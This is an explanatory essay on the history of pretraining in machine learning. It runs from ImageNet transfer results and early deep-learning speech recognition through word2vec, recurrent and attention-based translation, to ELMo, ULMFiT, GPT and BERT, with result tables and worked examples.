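| Training images | ImageNet weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
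| COCO, 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| COCO, 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| COCO, 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| COCO, 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| PASCAL VOC, 15,000 | 82.7 | 77.6 |

Pretraining on ImageNet did not change the final score with 10,000 or more COCO images, but raised it substantially with 3,500 or fewer. It also helped on PASCAL VOC, even though that dataset has 15,000 images. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect this is because PASCAL VOC has about two labelled objects per image, compared with seven in COCO, and only 20 categories instead of 80.

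Kaiming He and colleagues call ImageNet pretraining "a historical workaround" for a shortage of data and computing power. The PASCAL VOC row shows why it was so valuable. PASCAL VOC was the standard detection benchmark when R-CNN appeared, and even with the methods of 2018, networks trained on it from random initialization could not match pretrained ones.

Pretraining also did little for some classification tasks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 image-classification datasets. A network's accuracy on ImageNet closely predicted its accuracy on the other datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 for frozen networks and 0.96 for fine-tuned ones (1 would be a perfect match). But on two small datasets that required fine distinctions, starting from ImageNet weights was hardly better than starting from random ones. The published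 version adds that the designs that did best on ImageNet were still the most accurate on those two datasets. Vision researchers could therefore benefit from the ImageNet contest by reusing its weights or by copying its best designs.

The strong correlation may partly reflect the choice of datasets. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) reports that ImageNet accuracy predicts performance well on other datasets of images taken from the web, but less well on many datasets gathered in other ways.

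### Whether the labels were necessary

Vision's need for ImageNet's labels changed over time. In 2013, detection datasets were small, and few groups could have trained on billions of photographs. Methods that learned from unlabelled images already existed, but as late as 2016, Huh and colleagues wrote that none had beaten ImageNet pretraining, although some had come close. A million labelled photographs were therefore the best available way to get a reusable network, though half as many would probably have done nearly as well.

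The argument that pretraining would always need labels is much weaker. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) found that pretraining models to predict images' hashtags performed on par with the best methods on a range of vision tasks. By then, self-supervised methods were also learning from images without any labels.

In 2018, Ruder drew a similar lesson for language after reviewing work by Huh, Yosinski, Mahajan and their colleagues. He concluded that a counterpart to ImageNet only had to contain millions of training examples and be representative of the problems in its field. A dataset can meet both conditions without human labeling.

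## What deep learning achieved in speech and text before 2018, and why text gained less

Deep learning's first breakthrough on large datasets came in speech recognition, before AlexNet, according to *History of Natural Language Processing* (2026), lecture slides by Stanford's Christopher Manning. Text benefited more slowly. Between 2011 and 2016, neural networks came to roughly match hand-engineered systems on several basic text tasks and then clearly surpassed them in translation.

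### Speech recognition before AlexNet

A typical speech recogniser of the 2000s cut a recording into short slices and described each slice with a few dozen numbers. Researchers had designed the formulas for those numbers to discard what they thought irrelevant. A statistical model then estimated which speech sounds best matched each slice, and another component combined the sounds into words.

From 2009, several groups replaced the statistical model with a deep neural network and kept most of the rest of the speech recogniser. After the networks did well on TIMIT, a small benchmark of recorded sentences, the groups moved on to larger tasks. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) summarised the results from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The table gives the percentage of words each system got wrong, except for Bing, where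 it is the percentage of sentences.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Older system | Deep network | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7% |

The Google comparison understates the gain, because the older system had far more training data. On Switchboard, the network did as well as a combination of older systems trained on nearly seven times as much speech. By 2017, later networks had cut the Switchboard error rate to 8.0%, according to Manning's slides.

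Some of the evidence suggests that the networks were learning better features than people had designed. On TIMIT, the best network's error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower when its input was the strength of the sound in each frequency band instead of the usual, more processed features. But Hinton and colleagues credit most of the overall gain to the networks making good use of neighbouring slices of sound and learning to predict thousands of finely divided speech sounds instead of a few broad ones.

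### Near-parity on basic text tasks

In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), Collobert, Weston and colleagues tried one general approach on four standard text tasks. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Chunking marks out short phrases, and named entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. Semantic role labelling works out who did what to whom. In "John ate the apple", John is the eater and the apple is the thing eaten.

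The best existing systems used features that researchers had designed for each task through linguistic intuition, then trial and error. Harder tasks needed more features. A system for semantic role labelling, for example, would first parse the sentence into a grammatical tree, then record details such as the path through the tree from each phrase to the verb. Collobert and colleagues gave their networks little more than the words.

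For part-of-speech tagging, the table shows the percentage of words labelled correctly. The other scores run from 0 to 100, and both missed items and false ones lower them.

| Task | Engineered system | Network, labelled text only | With pretrained word vectors | With one hand-made feature as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97.24 | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.29 |
| Chunking | 94.29 | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.32 |
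| Named entities | 89.31 | 81.47 | 88.67 | 89.59 |
| Semantic roles | 77.92 | 70.99 | 74.15 | 74.72 |

The networks trailed on every task when they learned only from labelled text. Most words appeared too rarely in that text for a network to learn much about them. After this training, the words whose vectors were closest to that of "France" included "persuade" and "Blackstock".

Collobert and colleagues therefore spent seven weeks training a language model on 852 million words of unlabelled text from Wikipedia and Reuters. It learned to give a real stretch of eleven words a higher score than the same stretch with the middle word replaced. They copied its word vectors into the first layer of each task's network but did not use its other layers. The nearest neighbours of "France" were now "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany", and performance improved on all four tasks.

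With one hand-made feature added, such as a list of 8,000 known names, the networks then slightly outperformed the engineered systems on three tasks. They eliminated less than 3% of those systems' errors, compared with about a third on Switchboard. The comparison with engineered systems also leaves out a few stronger ones, including one that scored 95.23 on chunking.

### How word2vec learns its vectors

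Few groups could spend seven weeks training word vectors. In January 2013, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* introduced a method that needed much less computation and became known as word2vec. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues had removed the network's hidden layer to save computation, so word2vec is not really deep learning.

The skip-gram version of word2vec goes through a text one word at a time and learns to predict the words nearby. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the current word (v) and one for when it is a neighbour (u). The program multiplies the current word's v by a possible neighbour's u, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A high total, written u·v, means that the neighbour is likely.

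Turning these totals into exact probabilities would require a calculation for every word in the vocabulary, which can run to millions. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, used a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real neighbour, the program draws a few random words, between 2 and 20, and learns to tell the real one from the random ones. It adjusts the vectors to increase

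log σ(u·v) + Σ log σ(−uₖ·v)

where u belongs to the real neighbour, each uₖ to a random word, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the current word is "bank", with the vector (1, 0), and "money" is a real neighbour with the vector (0.5, 1). Their product is 0.5, which σ turns into a probability of 0.62. The correct answer is 1, so the probability is 0.38 too low. With a step size of 1, the program adds 0.38 times the vector for "money" to the vector for "bank", changing the vector for "bank" to about (1.19, 0.38). The probability rises to 0.73. For a random word such as "purple", the program would move the vector for "bank" away from the vector for that word.

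Training pushes the vectors of words that appear in similar contexts in similar directions, so "dog" and "puppy" end up close together without anyone labelling them as related. Some relationships, such as the one between a capital and its country, also correspond to directions. For example, taking the vector for "Madrid", subtracting "Spain" and adding "France" gives a point closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

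In the first word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues tested such analogies with vectors trained on the same text by different methods. Skip-gram answered 55% of the questions about meaning correctly, compared with 9% for a recurrent language model that had taken eight weeks to train on one processor. By October, an optimised version of skip-gram could process more than 100 billion words in a day on a single machine. GloVe, which Manning and two Stanford colleagues released in 2014, learned similar vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other.

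### Why one vector per word is not enough

Word2vec and GloVe give each spelling a single vector. "Bank" appears near "river" in some sentences and near "money" in others, and both kinds of sentence adjust the same vector. The result is roughly an average of the senses, weighted by how common each is. If the financial sense alone would have produced (1, 0) and the riverside sense (0, 1), and three-quarters of the uses were financial, the average would be (0.75, 0.25). A network would receive those numbers for "bank" even in "they fished from the bank".

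The vectors also leave out how words combine. Mikolov and colleagues give the example of "Air Canada", whose meaning does not follow from "air" and "Canada". They treated common phrases as single words, but this cannot be done for every sentence because there are too many to list.

The layers above the vectors therefore had to determine which "bank" a sentence meant. Those layers usually started from random weights, although Andrew Dai and Quoc Le experimented with pretraining a whole recurrent network in 2015. The network had to learn nearly everything about how words affect each other from a new task's labelled examples. Each of the four tasks that Collobert and colleagues studied had fewer than a million words of labelled training text.

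### How a recurrent network reads a sentence

Recurrent networks were the usual way to handle whole sentences. The network's memory is a list of numbers, h, which it updates at each word by combining the word's vector, x, with the previous memory:

hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b)

The network learns the weights W, U and b and uses the same ones at every word, so it can read a sentence of any length.

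Even a memory of one number can reflect word order. Let "dog" be 1, "bites" 0 and "man" −1, and let each new memory be tanh(x + 0.5h), where x is the current word's number and h is the previous memory, starting at zero. For "dog bites man" the memory goes from 0.76 to 0.36 to −0.67. For "man bites dog" it ends at +0.67. Simply adding the three words' numbers would give zero for both sentences.

The example also shows the main weakness of a simple recurrent network, which is that it quickly loses information about earlier words. Without "dog" at the start, the final memory would have been −0.76 instead of −0.67, a small difference after only two more words. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has extra weights that control what the memory keeps and drops, which helps it carry information across longer sequences.

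### Neural translation, 2014 to 2016

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, joined two LSTMs to translate English into French. The first read the English sentence and compressed it into 8,000 numbers. The second started from those numbers and wrote the French sentence one word at a time, taking in each word it had written before producing the next. They trained both LSTMs on 12 million translated sentences.

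BLEU, the standard measure for translation, scores from 0 to 100 how closely the output matches the wording of a human translation. Five such networks together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system, which translates short sequences of words and pieces them together. The best system from that year's contest scored 37.0, so neural translation had no victory in 2014 like AlexNet's in 2012.

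Feeding one network the English words in reverse order raised its translation score from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues could not fully explain the gain, but they suspected that it came from putting the first English words right before the first French ones.

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that encoding every sentence in a fixed number of values limited translation quality. Their remedy, attention, keeps a vector for each source word. Before writing each word, the network scores every source word for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the vectors. Suppose the network is translating "I am a student" and is about to write "étudiant". If "student" scores 3 and the other words score 0, "student" gets 87% of the weight. With attention, the network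 performed about as well as a leading phrase-based system.

Google combined attention with much deeper LSTMs two years later. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The raters scored the old phrase-based system, the new neural system and human translators on 500 sentences for each language pair. The table's last column shows how much of the old system's shortfall from a perfect 6 the new system removed.

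| Translation | Old system | Neural system | Human | Gap to human closed | Shortfall from 6 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
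| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

Google announced that its new system had reduced translation errors by 60%, but nobody counted individual errors. The figure matches how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new one closed. The new system closed between a quarter and a half of the gap to a perfect score, which is still a large improvement.

The test was also fairly easy. The sentences came from Wikipedia and news sites, and the raters saw each one without its context. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) lists missing context among three possible flaws in a later study in which Microsoft claimed to match human translators. But the paper also says that neural networks had "revolutionised" machine translation.

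### Manning's and Jordan's doubts

By 2015, several leading deep learning researchers were predicting that deep learning would transform language processing next. At a workshop that summer, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence compared language processing to a rabbit in the headlights of deep learning. Lawrence later called the remark "slightly glib" in *'NLP is a Rabbit in the Headlights' quote*.

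Manning replied in an essay that December, *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015), based partly on a presidential address to the Association for Computational Linguistics. Manning wrote that deep learning had helped with text, but that the gains had been "more modest than sudden 25% or 50% error reductions". Most had come from word vectors, not from networks with many layers. Manning thought the gains might well remain modest, and suggested that dramatic gains might be possible only in "true signal processing tasks" such as speech or object recognition.

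Manning was a leading figure in the field and a co-creator of GloVe, so he was well placed to judge, and the results of Collobert and colleagues fit his description. The speech figures make the contrast a little less sharp, though, because only one of the five large speech tasks, Switchboard, had an error reduction above 25%.

The essay also quotes Michael Jordan, a prominent machine learning researcher, who in 2014 found deep learning's results less convincing in language than in vision. He was also less convinced that the right approach to language was to combine huge amounts of data with "black-box learning architectures". Manning agreed about the results but was much less persuaded by Jordan's second point, and cited the new translation networks as an early sign of what deep models could do. When asked how he would spend a billion dollars on research, Jordan still chose a NASA-sized programme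 on language processing.

### Does the nature of text explain the gap?

Manning offers the idea about signal processing in one sentence. The fuller argument goes like this:

1. Deep networks help most when the raw input means little and the network has to discover useful features in it. Pixels and sound waves are like that.

2. Words are different, because they arrive as symbols that already carry meaning.

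3. Older text systems made good use of those symbols, so there was little error left to remove.

If all three are true, deep learning should gain less on text than on images or sound.

The speech results give the first premise some support. The two smallest gains, on YouTube and broadcast news, came when the networks received heavily engineered features as input. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this is only suggestive, but it fits AlexNet's success in learning its own features from pixels.

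The second premise is only half right, because a computer receives each word as an arbitrary number, without the meaning it has for a reader. In the dictionary that Collobert and colleagues used, "France" was number 454, which is unrelated to its being a country. Models still had plenty to discover about words, and vectors learned from plain text raised the score for recognizing named entities from 81.47 to 88.67.

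Google's translation experiments offer a more direct test, because Wu and colleagues also trained a network that received single letters, which, like single pixels, mean very little. This network scored 38.01 BLEU from English to French, compared with 37.90 for one that received whole words and 38.95 for the best version, which used fragments of words. From English to German, it scored half a point lower than the whole-word network. The letter-based networks were much slower, but using whole words instead of letters made little difference to translation quality.

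Simple methods get further with words than with pixels. A program can learn something useful by counting which words appear in a film review, while counting the pixels of each colour in a photograph reveals much less about what it shows. Word2vec improved on word counts without using a hidden layer. This helps explain why adding more layers seemed less urgent in text than in vision.

The third premise holds for some tasks but not others. Part-of-speech taggers already labelled more than 97% of words correctly, so a new method could add less than three points. But semantic role labelling had 22 points left to gain, and the network still scored 3.2 points below the engineered system, which a lack of room for improvement cannot explain. The network had to learn grammar from under a million labelled words, while the engineered system used parsers with a good deal of grammatical knowledge built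 in.

Translation is a problem for the whole argument because its input and output are both text, yet within a year of Manning's essay Google's system had removed 25% to 49% of the shortfall in human ratings. Translation had far more training examples than most text tasks. The public English–French dataset had 36 million sentence pairs, and Google's own collections were hundreds of times larger. Translators had produced these pairs in their normal work, so researchers didn't have to pay for labels. This suggests that the supply of examples mattered more than whether the input was text or pixels.

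The events of 2018 make it hard to believe that text itself set a low limit on what deep learning could achieve. Words were the same kind of symbol in 2018 as in 2015, but ELMo and BERT set records across many tasks at once. The difference was that researchers now pretrained many layers on plain text, so a new task's network no longer had to learn from scratch how words combine. This was close to the recipe Jordan had doubted, a general-purpose network trained on a very large amount of data.

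Text gained less from deep learning at first partly because simple methods already worked well on words and some popular tasks had little room for improvement. These reasons do not explain why deep learning did not transform the harder tasks until 2018.

Manning later revised the history in a similar way in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022). He wrote that deep learning gave researchers better models between 2013 and 2018, but that they still trained a separate one for each task from labelled examples. "Everything changed in 2018," he wrote, when large networks began to learn from unlabelled text. He suggested that historians may treat the years up to 2017 as part of the previous era.

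## How ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT carried pretraining into language

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained an LSTM on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned it to classify documents, about three years before pretraining whole networks changed language processing.

### Two attempts before 2018

Dai and Le pretrained an LSTM either to predict the next word or to compress a document into a list of numbers and reproduce the document from them. They then copied the weights into a classifier and continued training on labelled examples.

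An LSTM that started from random weights misclassified 13.5% of film reviews from the website IMDb, and one that started from word2vec vectors misclassified 10.0%. Pretraining the LSTM to reproduce its input lowered the error rate to 7.24%, slightly below the previous record of 7.42%. With next-word pretraining, the error rate was 7.64% according to the paper's table and 8.98% according to its text.

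The method did less well on about 10,700 one-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Pretraining on the dataset's own text did not help, and the next-word version did slightly worse than starting from random weights. The error fell from 20.3% to 16.7% only when Dai and Le pretrained on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews.

Howard and Ruder argue that this need for millions of documents of the right kind severely limited the method. That seems a little harsh, since the record IMDb result used at most 75,000 reviews. The narrow range of tests was probably a bigger problem. Dai and Le tested only document classification, usually after pretraining on similar text, so, as Ruder points out, it remained unclear whether one language model could serve many tasks. In 2016, *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* used language models to initialise networks that turn one sequence into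 another, but copied only the word vectors and the first LSTM layers.

In 2017 McCann and colleagues reused the part of their English–German translation network that processes the English sentence, a two-layer LSTM that runs in both directions. For each word, it outputs a vector of 600 numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. McCann and colleagues called these context vectors, or CoVe, and appended them to the ordinary word vectors at the input of other networks.

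CoVe's 3.5-point gain in question answering was its best result. On entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose only from 87.7% to 87.9%. The gains also depended on having a lot of translations. With 210,000 sentence pairs instead of 7 million, the gain in question answering shrank to 1.1 points. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) attributes CoVe's limited effect to the expense of such data. Most of the learning also still had to happen separately for each task, because the translation network stayed frozen and each task needed its own network, trained from random weights.

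### ELMo: word vectors that depend on the sentence

The four systems of 2018 all learned from plain text. They differed in what they predicted and in how researchers reused them.

| System | Pretraining task | Network | Text | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Predict the next word and, separately, the previous word | Two-layer LSTMs | About 30 million sentences in shuffled order | Frozen; supplies word vectors to another network |
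| ULMFiT | Predict the next word | Three-layer LSTM | Wikipedia articles, 103 million words | Fine-tuned in stages |
| GPT | Predict the next word | 12-layer Transformer | Over 7,000 unpublished books, 800 million words | Fine-tuned as a whole |
| BERT | Fill in hidden words; judge whether one passage follows another | 12- or 24-layer Transformer | The same book collection and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | Fine-tuned as a whole |

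ELMo came out a month after ULMFiT but was closer to CoVe. Peters and colleagues kept the idea of feeding context-dependent vectors into other networks and replaced translation with language modelling. A language model learns by minimising the loss

L = −Σₖ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

where tₖ is the kth word of the text, p is the probability the model gave that word after reading the words before it, log is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all the words. The loss would be zero only if the model had given every word a probability of 1. ELMo adds a second LSTM that works backwards, predicting each word from the words after it.

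This produces three vectors for every word: one for the word alone (h₀) and one from each of the two LSTM layers (h₁ and h₂), with both directions joined together. ELMo combines them into

γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

where the weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Each new task learns its own values for these four numbers, which is useful because the layers contain different information. When Peters and colleagues tested the LSTM layers separately, the first was slightly better for labelling parts of speech and the second for telling apart the senses of a word.

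ELMo thus avoids giving "bank" the same vector in every sentence. Peters and colleagues show this with "play". Its closest neighbours among GloVe vectors include "game", "playing" and "football". In ELMo, the vector for "play" in a sentence about Broadway was closest to the one for "play" in another sentence about actors, and the vector for "play" in a sentence about baseball was closest to one from another sentence about sport.

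Peters and colleagues added ELMo to an existing network for each of six tasks. One task was coreference, which means working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Another was question answering, tested on SQuAD, a benchmark of over 100,000 questions that a program answers by marking part of a Wikipedia paragraph.

| Task | Best earlier single system | Network without ELMo | With ELMo |
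|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Semantic roles | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Coreference | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Named entities | 91.9 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Sentiment, five grades | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |
| Entailment | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |

ELMo set a record on all six tasks, though it beat the previous record by only 0.1 points for entailment and 0.3 for named entities. The improvement was more remarkable for its breadth than its size. ELMo also reduced the need for labeled data. In labeling semantic roles, a network with ELMo did about as well with 1% of the training data as the same network without it did with 10%.

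### ULMFiT: fine-tuning in stages

ELMo still required a specially designed network for each task. Howard and Ruder instead turned the language model itself into the classifier, in three stages:

1. Train the language model on Wikipedia.

2. Continue training it to predict words in the new task's texts, such as film reviews, ignoring their labels.

3. Add two small layers that output a category, and fine-tune on the labelled examples.

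The main danger in the third stage is that large corrections erase what the model has learned. Howard and Ruder therefore trained only the last layer at first, then included one more layer after each pass through the data. They also made the step size 2.6 times smaller for each layer further down, so if the top layer used 0.01, the next used about 0.004. They raised the step sizes quickly at the start of training and then lowered them slowly.

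These details mattered a good deal. The table shows the percentage of mistakes with different versions of the third stage.

| Third stage | Film reviews | Types of question | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from random weights | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Train only the last layer | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| Fine-tune all layers in the ordinary way | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Full ULMFiT method | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

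Freezing every layer of a pretrained network except the last had worked well with ImageNet networks, but in the ULMFiT experiments it did worse than starting from random weights on two of the three datasets tested.

ULMFiT had the lowest error on all six datasets that Howard and Ruder tried, though its improvement at classifying questions by type was not statistically significant, with only 500 questions in the test set. On IMDb, it lowered the record error rate from 5.9% to 4.6%, using two models that read text in opposite directions.

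With 100 labelled news articles, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 2,000, a larger saving than the tenfold one for film reviews mentioned earlier. In both cases, the second stage used only the labelled texts. When it also used the rest of the dataset without labels, 100 labelled examples matched training from scratch on 5,000 for news and 10,000 for film reviews.

Pretraining on Wikipedia helped less when labels were plentiful, much as ImageNet pretraining did in object detection. With about 5,500 training examples, it nearly halved the error in classifying questions by type, from 10.67% to 5.69%. With 120,000 news articles, the error fell only from 5.52% to 5.38%. All six datasets were for text classification, so ULMFiT had not shown that its method would work for tasks such as question answering.

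### GPT and the Transformer

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) extended fine-tuning to a wider range of tasks and replaced the LSTM with a Transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the Transformer for translation.

Earlier translation networks used attention to look back at the source sentence. A Transformer also applies attention among the words of a single text, which replaces the recurrent memory. It multiplies each word's vector by learned weights to produce three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It then computes

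Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, holding the queries, keys and values. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ multiplies each word's query by every word's key, giving a score for every pair of words. Each key has dₖ entries. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the last step uses those weights to average the values. Without the division by √dₖ, long queries and keys would tend to produce very large scores, where the slope of softmax is almost zero.

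For example, suppose that in "they fished from the bank" each key has four entries, and the query for "bank" scores 4 with the key for "fished" and 0 with the keys for the other four words, including "bank" itself. Dividing by √4 leaves one score of 2 and four zeros. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "fished" gets e² / (e² + 4), or 65% of the weight, and each other word gets about 9%. The new vector for "bank" therefore comes mostly from "fished", which helps to separate the riverside sense from the financial one. The calculation for one word does not need the result for the word before it.

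GPT's network repeats this 12 times in each of its 12 layers, with different learned parameters each time. Later words always get zero weight, because otherwise the network could look up the word it has to predict. GPT uses the same loss as ELMo's forward LSTM, except that it reads at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. Radford and colleagues trained it on books because books contain long continuous passages, unlike the shuffled sentences used to train ELMo.

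Radford and colleagues adapted GPT to each task by rewriting the task as a single stretch of text and adding one output layer. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage and question to each possible answer in turn, then chose the answer with the highest score. They fine-tuned all the weights while continuing to train on next-word prediction, whose loss counted half as much as the task's.

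GPT set records on 9 of 12 datasets. It chose the right ending for 86.5% of short stories, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier system, and correctly answered 59.0% of a set of English exam questions, compared with a previous best of 53.3%. On an entailment dataset with only 2,490 training examples, it scored 56.0%, below an earlier system's 61.7%.

Radford and colleagues also found that it helps to pretrain more than word vectors. They varied how many pretrained layers they copied, and each additional layer improved the results. Copying all of them improved results by up to 9% on a large entailment benchmark.

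### How BERT learns from hidden words

A model that reads from left to right cannot use "river" to interpret "bank" in "the bank of the river". ELMo covers both directions by joining two separately trained LSTMs, but neither LSTM uses both sides of a word at once. Simply letting GPT read in both directions would not work either, because after one layer the vectors of neighbouring words would already contain information about the word the network had to predict.

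Devlin and colleagues avoided this by hiding some of the words. They chose 15% of the tokens in each text at random and trained BERT to recover them from everything else. The loss is

L = −(1/m) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x)

where m is the number of chosen positions, tᵢ is the original token at chosen position i, x is the text after the changes, and p is the probability BERT gives to the original token. The sum covers only the chosen positions.

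Take "my dog is hairy", an example from the paper, and replace "hairy" with a blank. BERT gives a score to each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but suppose that there are only four. "Hairy" scores 2, "friendly" and "asleep" score 1 each, and "apple" scores 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities:

p(hairy) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 13.83 = 0.53

The loss is −log 0.53, or 0.63. If training raises the score of "hairy" to 3 and leaves the other scores unchanged, its probability becomes 0.76 and the loss falls to 0.28. A network that gave all 30,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.3. The larger version of BERT had an average loss of about 1.17 on text held back from training, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 0.31 each time.

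The blank never appears in the tasks BERT is later used for. To reduce this mismatch, Devlin and colleagues inserted it in only 80% of the chosen positions, put a random token in another 10%, and left the rest unchanged. This mixture made little difference to fine-tuned models.

Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document, as it did in half of the training pairs. They intended this to help with tasks about pairs of texts, such as entailment. For each new task, they added one output layer and fine-tuned the whole network, much as with GPT.

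### BERT's results and what produced them

In the table, SQuAD 2.0 is a harder version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the paragraph. In SWAG, a system must pick the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The SQuAD scores measure how much the words in a system's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Best earlier system | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
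| GLUE | 72.8 (GPT) | 80.5 | not given |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.0 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| SWAG | 78.0 (GPT) | 86.3 | 85.0 (one expert) |

The SQuAD 1.1 score comes from combining seven BERT networks that had extra training on questions from another dataset. A single network with the same extra training scored 91.8, only just above the best earlier combination of networks. BERT's lead was clearer on GLUE, where a single model, fine-tuned separately for each task, closed 28% of the gap between GPT's score and a perfect score.

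BERT differed from GPT in several ways, including being trained on more text. Devlin and colleagues tested some of these differences with the smaller version of BERT, which is about the same size as GPT. Each row after the first changes the version in the row above it.

| Version | Entailment | Paraphrases | SQuAD 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 84.4 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Without the task of matching passages | 83.9 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
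| Trained to read only from left to right | 82.1 | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| With a new LSTM on top that reads both ways | 82.1 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Reading in both directions helped most on SQuAD, where it raised the score by ten points. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, since adding an LSTM trained from random weights to the left-to-right version of BERT recovered seven of those points. On entailment, the left-to-right version scored 82.1, the same as GPT, although it had trained on about four times as much text. The two scores come from different test sentences, but they suggest that the extra text alone did not help much.

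Larger models also did steadily better. Devlin and colleagues trained versions that differed in the number of layers and the length of the vector for each token. The loss column shows their figures converted to the average loss per hidden token.

| Layers | Vector length | Loss | Entailment | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 1.76 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| 6 | 768 | 1.54 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| 12 | 768 | 1.38 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
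| 12 | 1,024 | 1.26 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 1.17 | 86.6 | 87.8 |

The paraphrase dataset has only about 3,600 labelled examples. The largest BERT model has 340 million weights, and one would normally expect a network of that size to memorise so few examples. But after pretraining, it did better on this dataset than all the smaller versions.

Fine-tuning the whole network, as ULMFiT did, added little to BERT's score on recognizing named entities. When Devlin and colleagues froze BERT and passed its vectors to a small LSTM, as Peters and colleagues had done with ELMo, the system scored 96.1, compared with 96.4 for fine-tuning. It scored 91.0 when the LSTM received only BERT's first layer of word vectors, which do not depend on context. For this task at least, most of the benefit came from having many pretrained layers, whether they were frozen or fine-tuned.

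### One system or four?

BERT was easy to adopt because anyone could download its weights and use them to reproduce each of its published results in a few hours on one graphics card. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers about the history of their field. Those who discussed its longer cycles often named pretrained models as the latest change of method.

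Pretraining was already changing language processing when BERT achieved its high scores. Ruder had announced language's ImageNet moment before BERT appeared. By then, ELMo had improved results on six kinds of task with one language model, ULMFiT had shown how to fine-tune with very few labels, and GPT had applied nearly the same network to a dozen datasets. BERT used GPT's basic method with a different pretraining task, more text and a larger network.

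ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT together established pretraining in language, but only BERT had a large lead across many tasks, which made the method very hard to ignore. Devlin and colleagues give average scores on eight of GLUE's nine tasks. The best specialised systems before GPT, a different one for each task, averaged 74.0. A standard network with ELMo averaged 71.0 and GPT 75.1, so in mid-2018 a researcher could still reasonably have preferred a specialised system. The larger version of BERT averaged 82.1 and beat the specialised systems on every task.

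All this fits the second meaning of "ImageNet moment", the arrival of a pretrained model that others can reuse. One researcher who had worked in vision made the same comparison in an interview with Gururaja and colleagues. The researcher recalled that after AlexNet, every other vision paper seemed to fine-tune an ImageNet network on some new dataset, and that a similar wave of papers followed BERT.

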